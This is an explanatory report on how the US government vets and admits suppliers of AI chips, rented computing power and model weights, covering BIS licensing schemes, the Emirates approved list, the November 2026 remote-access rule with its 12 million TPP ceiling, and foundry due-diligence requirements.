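# Vetting and Admitting Suppliers of AI Chips, Computing Power and Model Weights

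## What does it mean to admit a supplier to a controlled market?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depends on three goods whose trade is restricted by governments and by some large buyers and marketplaces. AI chips are processors that do the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Computing power is the use of those chips, which customers usually rent over a network from a data centre. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Admitting a supplier means giving a named firm standing permission to take part in one of these markets. Unlike an ordinary permit, admission does not require the firm to ask again for each sale.

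In July 2026, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, changed its rules for the United Arab Emirates. Under *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, published in the Federal Register, sellers may ship advanced AI chips without a licence to two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, to the country's government agencies, and to eight US firms and their subsidiaries, including Microsoft and OpenAI. Sellers need a licence to supply any other company in the Emirates, including MGX, though BIS intends to look favourably on applications that involve MGX. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, notes that BIS kept this arrangement when it overhauled its chip rules in November 2026.

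### From the chip designer to the download site

An AI chip starts with a designer such as NVIDIA or AMD, which designs the circuit but owns no factory. A fabricator, or foundry, makes the circuit on silicon wafers. A packager then cuts up the wafers, mounts the chips and tests them. US rules call the packager an OSAT, for "outsourced semiconductor assembly and test". BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) covers both foundries and OSATs. Server makers put the finished chips into machines; NVIDIA lists servers with four or eight of its H200 chips. The servers go, directly or through distributors, to data centre operators, which supply the building, electricity and network and rent out the computing power. Model developers use that computing power to train models. They may keep the weights on their own servers and charge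 for answers, or release an open-weight model by putting the weights on a download site such as Hugging Face.

Much of this happens outside the United States, but US rules still apply to a great deal of it through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American control to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology. The November 2026 revision kept the rule's worldwide scope for advanced chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

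Most firms in the supply chain both buy and sell, so a gatekeeper may need to examine the same firm twice, once as a buyer and once as a seller. Data centre operators have caused the most trouble. A regulator may be content for an operator to receive chips, but the operator may then sell computing power to a customer who is not allowed to receive the chips themselves. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a lawyers' commentary, describes this problem in the mid-2020s. Companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they apparently could rent time on them elsewhere. Meanwhile, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips.

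BIS responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to a company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. An operator that takes on such a customer later may need authorisation for chips it has already installed, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

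Whether this is new law is disputed. An older rule required a licence to export chips "for an entity" of this kind, and BIS now maintains that the phrase always covered some rentals, for example where a restricted-country company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deployments contestable. Under BIS's reading, some operators broke the law while running businesses they thought were lawful.

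The November rule also uses new official terms. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented as the start of an "era of super intelligence". Federal agencies now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". Only the label changed. The order's definition, which Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes, covers the technologies that US statute already defines as artificial intelligence. An "SI semiconductor" in a rule of November 2026 is therefore an ordinary AI chip, with no special connection to what researchers call superintelligence, a hypothetical system that surpasses people in every field. Agencies need not revise earlier regulations, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, so both sets of terms will remain in use for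 some time.

### Chips, computing power and weights

Chips are the easiest of the three goods to police because they are physical objects. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how states could check one another's compliance with a treaty on AI. It recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, since few firms make the chips and inspectors can count them on site and install cameras to check that none leave. Searching for data centres is less reliable because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. Smuggling is an obvious weakness of tracking chips, since a chip that leaves the supply chain before anyone records it is never counted.

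Computing power is a service, so an operator can quickly cut off a customer, whereas a chip seller has no such control over chips it has already shipped. This gives a gatekeeper an advantage, but cutting off a customer does nothing about models the customer has already trained. It is also hard to know when to cut someone off, because an operator can measure how much computing power a customer uses and still have little idea what it is for. Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to tell what chips are doing from outward signs such as power consumption, at least when a well-resourced state is trying to hide the work.

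Model weights are stored as files, so they are easy to copy. The open-weight model Llama 2 70B consists of about 70 billion numbers. At two bytes each, they take up 140 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in under twenty minutes. The original holder still has the weights and may never learn that they were copied. Deleting one copy has no effect on the others, so the weights cannot be recalled. A gatekeeper therefore has to act before weights are released or stolen, and Scher and Thiergart suggest security strong enough to keep them inside a closely watched data centre.

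US export law has moved away from controlling weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a control category for the weights of certain advanced models. BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it removed the category, according to Holland & Knight. US export controls are now strictest on the goods that are easiest to count, because the same revision tightened the controls on chips and extended them to rented computing power.

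### Admission, licence, blacklist and technical limit

Governments have four main instruments for all this, and news reports often blur them.

Admission approves a firm, whereas a licence approves a single transaction and does not bind the decision on the next. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened a path for selling NVIDIA's H200 and similar chips to customers in China, uses licences and gives neither seller nor buyer a standing right to trade. BIS decides each application case by case, and the applicant must show, among other things, that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of the volume shipped to US customers and that the receiving data centre screens its own users.

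Admission saves little paperwork. BIS estimated that the whole Emirates rule, which covers much more than chips, would eliminate about 50 licence applications and 25 hours of form-filling a year. The greater benefit is presumably that an admitted firm can plan a data centre without worrying that BIS will refuse a later shipment.

A blacklist lets everyone trade except the firms on it, whereas an admission list keeps out everyone it does not name. The best-known American blacklist is the Entity List, whose members face licence requirements that their competitors do not. BIS also runs an admission list, the Validated End-User programme, for foreign firms that may receive specified goods without a licence for each shipment. Additions to the Entity List and removals from the Validated End-User programme appeared in the same issue of the Federal Register in December 2024, under the title *Foreign-Produced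 Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). Removal from the programme returns a firm to the ordinary licence requirements, while addition to the Entity List imposes extra ones. The difference between the lists also matters for evasion, because a newly registered shell company that no official has heard of will pass a blacklist but fail an admission list.

The remaining instrument, a technical limit, restricts the product no matter who holds it. The simplest version is a slower chip made for some markets. More ambitious proposals would build the restriction into faster chips. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that report their own location by timing signals to servers around the world. They also describe groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast links to each other but a very slow link to the outside. Such a group could run models that answer users' questions but could not usefully join a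 large training run. In principle these limits remove the need to trust the buyer, but the buyer has the chip in its building and can attack it, and anyone who extracts a chip's secret key could fake its location. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the methods they surveyed needed years of further research.

Governments use these instruments together. Approval under the Emirates rule does not override BIS's separate restrictions on particular end users and end uses, so a seller still has to check those before shipping to an approved firm.

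### Tests and gatekeepers

One common ground for admitting a supplier is accreditation, a finding by an authorised assessor that the supplier meets a published standard. FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, is an example. Accreditation is reliable only if the assessor is independent, and BIS faced this problem when it required laboratory tests of chips bound for China. Its January 2026 rule accepts only laboratories with US headquarters and no financial interest in any party to the sale, and it lets the laboratory choose which chips to sample. Those laboratories assess products rather than firms, but an assessor of firms needs the same independence.

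Under a membership test, a supplier gets in by joining a body that the gatekeeper recognises, such as a consortium, so admission depends a good deal on whether the other members will accept it. The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), an executive order on selling complete packages of American AI abroad, led to an arrangement of this type.

A supplier passes a threshold test if it falls on the right side of a line, which may concern its size, ownership or finances. Thresholds are easy to apply and predict, but people can also see exactly what they have to get around. The November 2026 rule limits how much computing power a data centre may provide to restricted-country companies before the licence requirement applies. The obvious way around this limit is to split the work between two sites, so BIS counts linked data centres as one, as Holland & Knight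 explain.

The Emirates list does not fit any of these types well. BIS assesses US national security and foreign policy interests case by case, considering each applicant's ability to comply and track record. It has published no pass mark, so it can weigh factors that no standard would capture, but applicants have little way of telling in advance whether they will succeed.

The effect of the tests also depends on who applies them. An export authority such as BIS can impose legally binding conditions, including on sales between two foreign companies. A public buyer, such as a ministry that purchases cloud services, controls only its own spending, but it can attach almost any condition to its purchases that suppliers will accept. A private exchange, such as a website where data centres offer spare computing hours, can set terms and expel sellers that break them. Their incentives also differ.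 The public buyer suffers directly if it picks a bad supplier, while an exchange that earns a fee on every trade has some reason to admit more sellers than it should.

The agency that officially admits suppliers does not always write the test or carry it out. In the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS attributed the November rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Companies do much of the checking under that rule. An exporter has to find out how a foreign data centre vets its customers, including who owns them.

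### How US rules measure a chip

Many of the American thresholds use a unit called total processing performance (TPP). The definition is in Technical Note 2 to entry 3A090 of the US control list:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. The factor of 2 is there because the industry usually counts a multiply-accumulate as two operations. Chipmakers' data sheets already include this factor, so one can simply multiply the listed speed by the bit length. Chips process shorter numbers faster, and multiplying by the length largely cancels the difference. If a chip's score varies with bit length, the highest score counts.

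NVIDIA lists the H200's speed as 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. A footnote in the data sheet (NVIDIA, 2023) marks this figure "With sparsity", meaning that it assumes a shortcut for data containing many zeros. According to NVIDIA's data sheet for the closely related H100, speeds without the shortcut are half the listed values. Halving the H200's figure as well gives 1,979, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The 16-bit figures give the same TPP because the speed halves as the bit length doubles.

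BIS's own example confirms the halved figure. The January 2026 rule gives the H200 as an example of a chip with a TPP below 21,000, whereas the undivided speed would have produced 31,664. TPP can also be added up across a whole data centre. The ceiling in the November rule is 12 million TPP, so an operator could set aside at most 757 H200s for restricted-country companies, or just under 95 eight-chip servers.

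## How are data centre operators approved to receive advanced chips?

Since October 2024 BIS has designed four schemes to decide which data centre operators outside the United States may receive advanced AI chips. Two are no longer law: the Data Center Validated End User (VEU) authorisation, and the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced. The Emirates list still applies, and a worldwide control on data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other restricted countries has applied since 19 November 2026. Under the November control, an operator mostly has to convince whoever sells it the chips, rather than US officials as in the earlier schemes.

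| Scheme | What the examiner looks at | Who examines |
|---|---|---|
| Data Center VEU (October 2024) | The operator's sites, security and customers, and its government's assurances | Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments |
| Universal and national VEUs (January 2025) | The operator's headquarters and compliance, and where it puts its computing power | BIS |
| Emirates list (July 2026) | The operator's compliance record, alongside US foreign policy interests | Secretary of Commerce, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser |
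| Data centre control (November 2026) | How much computing power goes to restricted-country companies | The chip seller and the operator, then BIS if the sale needs a licence |

### The Data Center VEU of October 2024

BIS already ran a VEU programme for companies in China and India. Its members included Boeing's composites plant in Tianjin and the Chinese sites of Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment. The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) adapted the programme to data centres. An operator could apply for a site in any country where advanced chips required a licence, except countries under a US arms embargo. This made sites in the Emirates eligible at the time but excluded those in China.

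The operator had to list its current and potential customers, unless the law forbade it or circumstances were exceptional. It also had to describe any business or corporate relationship with organisations on US blacklists, including the Entity List, a list of military end users, and the sanctions lists of the Treasury and State Departments. Because corporate relationships include ownership, officials could look for sanctioned companies among the operator's owners as well as its customers.

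Most of the application concerned security. For each site that would house the chips, the operator described the physical protection, such as round-the-clock monitoring, and the rules on which employees could enter the building or log in to the machines. It also submitted an information security plan covering compliance with the standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (a US government body), activity logs, staff vetting and incident handling. A cloud provider had to explain how it would manage its tenants' identities and access.

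In one part of the plan, the operator had to state what the chips were for and how much computing power those uses required. An operator that had justified 2,000 chips for weather forecasting would then have trouble explaining an order for 20,000. The rest of the application covered the operator's network and service providers, its method for keeping prohibited vendors out of its supply chain, and its staff training on export controls.

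The End-User Review Committee, made up of officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments, decided whether to approve operators. It considered the operator's compliance record, its relationships with US and foreign companies, and its ability to prevent chip theft and misuse of computing power. It also considered whether officials needed to inspect the site before approval and whether the operator agreed to inspections afterwards.

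An otherwise suitable operator could be rejected because of its government. The committee considered whether the host country had assured the United States that the technology would be used safely and securely. The operator's national government had to approach the Commerce and State Departments to give these assurances. The committee also considered the quality of the host country's export controls.

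BIS would then send a successful applicant a letter with conditions tailored to the risk. These could include a ceiling on computing power for companies or countries of concern. BIS therefore had the idea behind its November 2026 control two years earlier, when it planned to set such ceilings operator by operator. Approval covered particular sites, and the operator could move chips within the country only to another of its own authorised sites. Every six months it had to report its chip stock, its customers and how they were using the chips.

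This published test was far more detailed than those of the Emirates list and the November 2026 control. Much of it relied on the operator's description of itself, but officials could compare that description with inspections and half-yearly customer lists. Officials also had to spend a lot of time on each applicant, which was manageable for a small programme, and BIS expected only ten applications. An operator that failed could still apply for ordinary licences, so it lost little by trying, though it had shown the US government its customer list.

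### The AI Diffusion Rule's universal and national VEUs

Three months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a much broader scheme, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world, then relaxed it depending on where the buyer was based. *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), by the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed, compares the result to Allied rationing in the First World War. It describes a US-led group of countries with almost unrestrained access, countries under an arms embargo with none, and dozens in between, including India, Israel, Poland and the Emirates, with national quotas measured in total processing performance (TPP).

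BIS split the Data Center VEU to match these country groups. A universal VEU let companies based in the US-led group build data centres in many countries under one approval. The operator had to tell BIS 60 days before moving chips between countries under the authorisation or building in a country it had not previously reported. BIS could then impose a licence requirement or extra conditions.

The Diffusion Rule, as reprinted by CustomsMobile, a site that republishes US trade regulations, also barred a universal VEU from placing more than 25% of its total AI computing power outside the US-led group. The rule allowed no more than 7% in any single country outside the group. BIS also counted the chips of the operator's parents and subsidiaries, so a company could not avoid the limits by transferring its foreign data centres to a subsidiary.

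Suppose an operator has 100,000 H100s, all inside the group, and wants to expand into middle-tier countries without moving any of them. At 15,832 TPP each, they total about 1.58 billion TPP. Every chip added abroad also increases the total, so unless the operator first builds more at home, it can add at most 33,333 H100s (about 528 million TPP), a third of what it has there. Those chips would then be 25% of the new total of 133,333. Under the 7% limit, no single country could hold more than 9,333 of them, so the operator would have to spread them over at least four countries. If it bought NVIDIA's newer B200s instead, at about 36,000 TPP each, it could install about 14,600.

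A national VEU let a company from a middle-tier country import chips outside its country's quota. Hughes Hubbard & Reed calculated that certification would allow one company more than six times as much computing power as the whole country could otherwise import. Uncertified companies would share the quota, and early orders would use it up, so the firm warned of a race among importers. Each customer could also place small orders totalling up to 26.9 million TPP per year, roughly 1,700 H100s.

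Operators seeking national VEU status would have had to review their compliance programmes and their business with countries under an arms embargo. Hughes Hubbard & Reed singled out the "high probability" standard, under which a company can be responsible for what it had strong reason to suspect as well as what it knew. The certification drew on existing rules about military customers and newer ones about outbound investment. Under this design, whether an operator could receive chips depended heavily on its nationality, even for two companies with identical security.

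No company ever had to comply with the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave companies 120 days from publication, and a full year for three of the numbered requirements in the VEU section of the regulations, according to a BIS notice. On 13 May 2025, two days before the 120 days ended, BIS announced after protests from industry and US allies that it would not enforce the rule, so there is no record of how the quotas would have worked in practice. The text stayed in the regulations, and CustomsMobile's copy from late August 2026 still contained the universal VEU conditions. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, along with the Data Center VEU and the control on model weights.

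### The Emirates list of July 2026

BIS took a simpler approach with the Emirates, listing approved companies by name in the regulations. The eight US companies are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. They and their subsidiaries may also use Strategic Trade Authorization, a licence exception for other restricted goods, to import items such as thermal imaging cameras for data centre security. The two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, are approved only for advanced computing goods. Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, are approved for all of these goods, but their approval does not extend to state-owned companies or government contractors.

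A company that wants to join the list requests an advisory opinion from BIS, as VEU applicants did. Under the rule in the Federal Register, the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser. BIS then has five days to tell the applicant. The Defense and Energy Departments, which had seats on the VEU committee, have no formal role.

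The published criteria are a single sentence, which provides for a case-by-case assessment that includes the applicant's compliance record. That sentence formally covers applications to use Strategic Trade Authorization, and for chips the rule only directs applicants to the same procedure. Applicants for the Data Center VEU knew they had to provide a customer list, a security plan for every site and an estimate of computing power by use. BIS may well request the same documents from Emirati applicants, but it has not published a requirement to provide them or to report every six months on how customers use the chips.

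The Emirates list also differs from the Data Center VEU in approving companies rather than sites. Its address column says only "reserved" for G42 and Core42. An official checking on a VEU knew which buildings to visit, but an approved Emirati company can open a new data centre without asking BIS to add it.

BIS justified this lighter test by citing facts about the country as a whole, including the Emirates' export controls, their cooperation with the United States on AI since May 2025, and the American export control officer stationed there. These are reasons to expect that someone will notice missing chips. But BIS also cited the Emirates' military support for the United States and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the American economy, which have no obvious connection to whether a particular operator will keep its chips secure. The lighter test therefore looks partly like a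 diplomatic concession, and operators in other countries could not earn it simply by copying G42's security.

The approval for G42 and Core42 expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS expects both to have become US companies by then. If they have not, they must apply through the ordinary procedure to stay on the list. The rule does not define what becoming a US company involves. It could mean moving the headquarters, incorporating in an American state or selling a majority of the shares to Americans, but only a sale would remove the existing owners' control.

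### The November 2026 rule and its 12 million TPP ceiling

After BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule, operators in much of the world needed no approval. BIS enforced the licence requirement for chips going to certain groups of countries and to companies from restricted countries, wherever they operated. A locally owned data centre in Malaysia, for example, could buy advanced chips without approval.

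Under the November rule, operators still have no general duty to apply for approval. The licence requirement applies once a seller knows that a data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies from restricted countries. These are Macau and 22 countries, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS reviews applications case by case and allows no licence exceptions.

Twelve million TPP is quite a small amount of hardware. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, and the 758th chip of either type would exceed the ceiling. The National Law Review puts the newer B300 at about 54,000 TPP, so the 223rd would exceed it. NVIDIA sells B300s in racks of 72, so an operator could give restricted-country companies three full racks but not four. Because BIS set a fixed TPP ceiling, the permitted number of chips will fall whenever a faster chip comes out, even though the permitted computing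 power stays the same.

The ceiling is less than half of the Diffusion Rule's allowance for small orders. The law firm WilmerHale's alert *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) predicts that more companies will exceed it. But the old allowance counted all the chips a customer received in a year, while the new ceiling counts only the computing power that restricted-country companies can use. A data centre with 100,000 B300s and no such customers is far below the ceiling.

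TPP measures speed, so the ceiling does not appear to depend on how long the chips are rented. On a plain reading, an operator would exceed it by renting 800 H100s to a Chinese company for an afternoon, but could rent out 700 for three years without a licence, even though the longer rental would be far more useful for training a model.

Operators also have to work out which sites to count together, because BIS treats "linked" data centres as one. Data centres are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data "as a unified whole", and the link can be purely digital. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider running the computing power for restricted-country customers separately.

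It is less clear whether BIS adds separate customers together. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rented 100 H100s from the same operator, they would together use 15.8 million TPP, which is over the ceiling, but each would use only about 1.6 million. WilmerHale describes a calculation that covers all access provided to restricted-country companies, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes the trigger as computing power provided to "a" restricted-country company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) concludes that the rule does not clearly settle the question. Adding customers together is the safer assumption for an operator, since the ceiling would otherwise do little to limit a data centre with many medium-sized Chinese customers.

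### How sellers vet operators

A seller needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use, which in export law includes awareness that the use is highly probable. This might tempt sellers to ask few questions, but BIS requires them to obtain information about how the data centre screens its customers and to be able to show it to BIS. If the operator refuses or cannot answer adequately, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

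The operator's screening must cover direct and indirect ownership and control. According to the National Law Review, BIS wants to stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. A new company headquartered in Singapore may therefore still need investigation if a Chinese parent controls it.

Operators sometimes have to investigate their customers' customers too. The rule covers computing power that a data centre provides to an unrestricted customer if that customer is training models for a restricted-country company, helping to train them, or providing models to one. A French start-up that rents chips and sells a Chinese retailer access to its model could be such a customer. Operators often won't know who buys their customers' products, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects them to need new contract terms to find out.

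A company also cannot avoid these duties by putting the chips inside a foreign-made machine. US rules normally ignore small amounts of American content in foreign goods, but Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026) explains that this allowance does not apply here. The control also covers anyone who possesses the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them. Sellers must warn recipients that a later change to a restricted use will need authorisation, according to the National Law Review.

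NVIDIA has reportedly set a simpler commercial condition, requiring operators to get 51% of their business from non-Chinese customers. This is consistent with the older "for an entity" rule, which BIS now applies to a data centre where a restricted-country company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than 50% of the computing power. An operator that meets NVIDIA's condition should have no Chinese majority user if its customers' shares of its business roughly match their shares of its computing power. But an operator that charged Chinese customers less might meet the condition while giving them most of its capacity. Holland & Knight quotes BIS's advice that companies in violation of the BIS rule "should submit a voluntary self disclosure".

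Meeting the 51% condition also does not ensure compliance with the new ceiling, so a seller has to check both the proportion and the amount of computing power that Chinese companies receive. If a data centre with 2,000 H100s provides 49% of its capacity to Chinese companies, they have no majority, but they receive 15.5 million TPP, so further shipments need a licence. If a data centre with 1,000 H100s provides 60% to one Chinese company, that company receives only 9.5 million TPP, which is below the ceiling, but it is the primary user under the older rule.

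Having sellers do the vetting spreads the work across many more people than BIS could employ, and sellers can refuse to ship to uncooperative operators. But sellers lose money when they refuse, and they see an operator's screening procedures rather than its machines. The VEU committee could send government officials to the operator, and they had no sale to lose. How well the November arrangement works will probably depend on whether BIS punishes sellers that accept weak answers.

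The new control does not apply to data centres inside the United States because chips installed there have not been exported. The National Law Review concludes that the rule does not cover computing power rented from them. If a Chinese company can no longer rent 1,000 H100s from an unlicensed operator in Thailand, this rule would not stop it from renting them in Texas.

### Exemptions, deadlines and the five new licence countries

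Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose the next video on a social media site or suggest products in an online shop, are exempt because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) judged that they "do not pose the same national security threat". The tool must be designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest content, products or services, and must not generate new content. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. Chips that are also used to train a language model do not qualify, though it may be difficult to tell from outside whether they are being used that way.

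A data centre that was already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted-country companies has 90 days to obtain a licence if it wants to continue, or it will "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates the deadline as 17 February 2027 and stresses that the operator must have the licence by then, as a pending application is not enough. The rule does not define "significant volume", though WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12 million TPP ceiling. Goods already on their way when the rule took effect had 30 days to arrive under the old terms.

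The rule also now requires a licence for chips shipped to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, however the data centre uses them, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. BIS decides these applications case by case, considering how effective the country's export controls are and how well the country cooperates on enforcement. Steptoe reports that applications for the same chips have a presumption of approval for many other countries on BIS's control lists, so a Singaporean operator may face a harder review than one in a country that has needed licences for years.

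Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent do not need this destination licence, provided that the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. They must still comply with the 12 million TPP ceiling. An American-owned data centre in Malaysia can therefore receive chips without a licence, while a Malaysian-owned one with the same customers and equally good security has to apply. BIS is using nationality as a substitute for vetting. This is easy to administer, and an American parent is easier to punish, but nationality is weak evidence of how carefully a particular site screens its tenants.

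With the Data Center VEU gone, the Malaysian operator also has no similar way to earn standing approval. It can only apply for licences and hope that its government's reputation improves. Governments have a reason to cooperate, because BIS has threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter licensing on countries that tolerate evasion, and to lower their status in the export control system.

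### Does BIS have authority over computing services?

The legal objection starts with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in which Congress authorised BIS to regulate exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries of items under US jurisdiction. Renting time on a chip does not move the chip. BIS used to advise that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR" (Export Administration Regulations), because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. Cloud companies widely relied on that guidance.

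WilmerHale also points to BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let BIS control foreign adversaries' access to chips through cloud services. BIS apparently thought it needed a new statute for this. Congress has not passed the bill, and WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority for every part of the November rule.

BIS defends the rule as "a logical extension of existing controls". The rule requires sellers to have a licence for chips and servers because of what the data centre will do with them. For chips already installed, BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer within the country. On this view, BIS is still regulating goods even when the chips stay in the same rack under the same operator.

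This argument is fairly conventional for new shipments. BIS has long restricted ordinary goods when the buyer intends to use them in missiles, and a data centre's customers are likewise part of how it will use the chips. The treatment of installed chips is harder to defend, because an operator that signs a Chinese customer has not shipped anything or handed its machines to anyone. The 90-day deadline looks especially open to challenge. WilmerHale observes that BIS does not identify which prohibition a licence for those existing services would lift. An operator might win on this point in court but still suffer commercially, because it depends on future shipments of American chips.

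BIS issued the measure as an interim final rule, which binds companies while the public comments on it. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies comment on the 12 million TPP ceiling and on how BIS adds up linked sites. The comment period closes on 19 January 2027, 29 days before existing data centres must have their licences.

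## How are chip designers, factories and sellers vetted?

A company that is barred from buying advanced AI chips, and from renting much time on them, can try designing its own and paying a foreign factory to make them. To prevent this, the US government has since January 2025 required factories to treat almost any modern processor as a controlled AI chip until a trusted party confirms that it is not. Companies that sell finished AI chips to China have had to meet separate conditions since January 2026. The US Defense Department has accredited some of its chip suppliers for much longer, because it fears sabotage.

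### The TSMC chips in Huawei's processors

In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart to find out who made them, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a chip from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading-edge chips. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of US export controls. The company reported the finding to the US Commerce Department and halted shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese designer whose chip matched the one in Huawei's processor. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later reported, citing government sources, that TSMC had made more than two million of the chips.

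TSMC's customer Sophgo was not yet on the Entity List, so a check of its name would have turned up nothing. TSMC would have had to work out from the order itself that the chip was too powerful to sell to a Chinese buyer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already had a warning sign for such orders. From October 2023, a fabricator had to investigate if the product would contain more than 50 billion transistors (the tiny switches that make up a chip) along with high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI processors. In its January 2025 rule, BIS explained why this was not enough. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors are still fast enough to need a licence. A customer could also order a chip just below the threshold and pay another company to package it into something more powerful. Fabricators could not always check the design themselves, because their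 contracts might forbid them to analyse a customer's design file, which is hard to judge anyway.

BIS also added 14 companies in China, including Sophgo, and two in Singapore to the Entity List that month. The listings stopped those companies but not others that BIS had yet to identify, so it also changed what a fabricator must assume about every customer.

### The presumption and how to overcome it

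The presumption covers logic chips, which compute rather than store data, if the fabricator makes them on a "16/14 nanometer node" (a generation of manufacturing process) or a more advanced one. It also covers any logic chip with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the silicon instead of lying flat. A fabricator or packager that wants to ship such a chip must treat it as a data-centre AI chip under entry 3A090.a of the US control list.

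BIS chose the node as its test because a fabricator knows its own process without asking the customer. The drawback is that the 16-nanometre generation is about ten years old and turns up in phones, televisions and cars, so most of the chips under suspicion are harmless. As BIS wrote the rule in January 2025, a fabricator could clear a chip in three ways:

- The designer has "approved" or "authorized" status with BIS.
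- The fabricator packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the finished product has few enough transistors.
- An approved packager does the packaging and gives the same attestation.

"Few enough" means under 30 billion transistors. If the product has no HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for shipments completed in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. BIS's explanation of the rule gives no limit for 2028. For comparison, NVIDIA's H100 has about 80 billion transistors.

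Nobody actually counts the transistors. BIS uses an estimate:

approximate transistor count = transistor density of the process × area of the chip

The density is the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre. If a process fits 90 million and the chip measures 300 square millimetres, the estimate is 27 billion transistors, which is under the limit. A designer cannot lower the estimate by claiming to have left half the chip empty, because BIS counts what would fit. But if a packager puts two of these chips side by side in one product, BIS counts them together, and the total of 54 billion is well over the limit. BIS therefore wants the attestation from whoever does the packaging, because a fabricator that ships bare chips to a stranger doesn't know how many will end up in each product.

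A real AI chip is still controlled even if it is cleared of the presumption. NVIDIA is an approved designer, for example, but its H200 still needs a licence for export to China. Approved status only allows the fabricator to rely on the designer's own figures for the chip's speed. The arrangement therefore depends on how BIS chooses which designers to approve.

### Approved and authorised designers

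BIS initially named 33 approved designers. Most are large American companies such as Apple, Intel and Qualcomm, but the list also includes Taiwan's MediaTek, Germany's Infineon, Japan's Sony and less obvious names such as the payments company Block. The 24 approved packagers include specialists such as Amkor and ASE, as well as TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which also fabricate chips. BIS and other agencies vetted the packagers using public and government information.

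A company that wants to join either list asks BIS for an advisory opinion, sends details of its identity, ownership and record-keeping, and certifies that it will follow the rules. The End-User Review Committee decides on much the same grounds as it used for the Data Center VEU, including the applicant's compliance record and its home country's export controls. BIS does not let restricted-country companies apply, because their governments might press them to lie to a fabricator. Applicants must also have already designed or packaged chips, or have credible plans to do so.

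When the committee drew up the first lists, it also asked whether a company had a "longstanding history" of buying advanced chips, and BIS intends to apply the same factors to later decisions. Such a history is reasonable evidence of honesty because front companies are usually new, but start-ups lack one too. A company that is refused faces no penalty or extra licence requirement and may apply again. Once approved, a company must promptly report any important change to the information it gave BIS.

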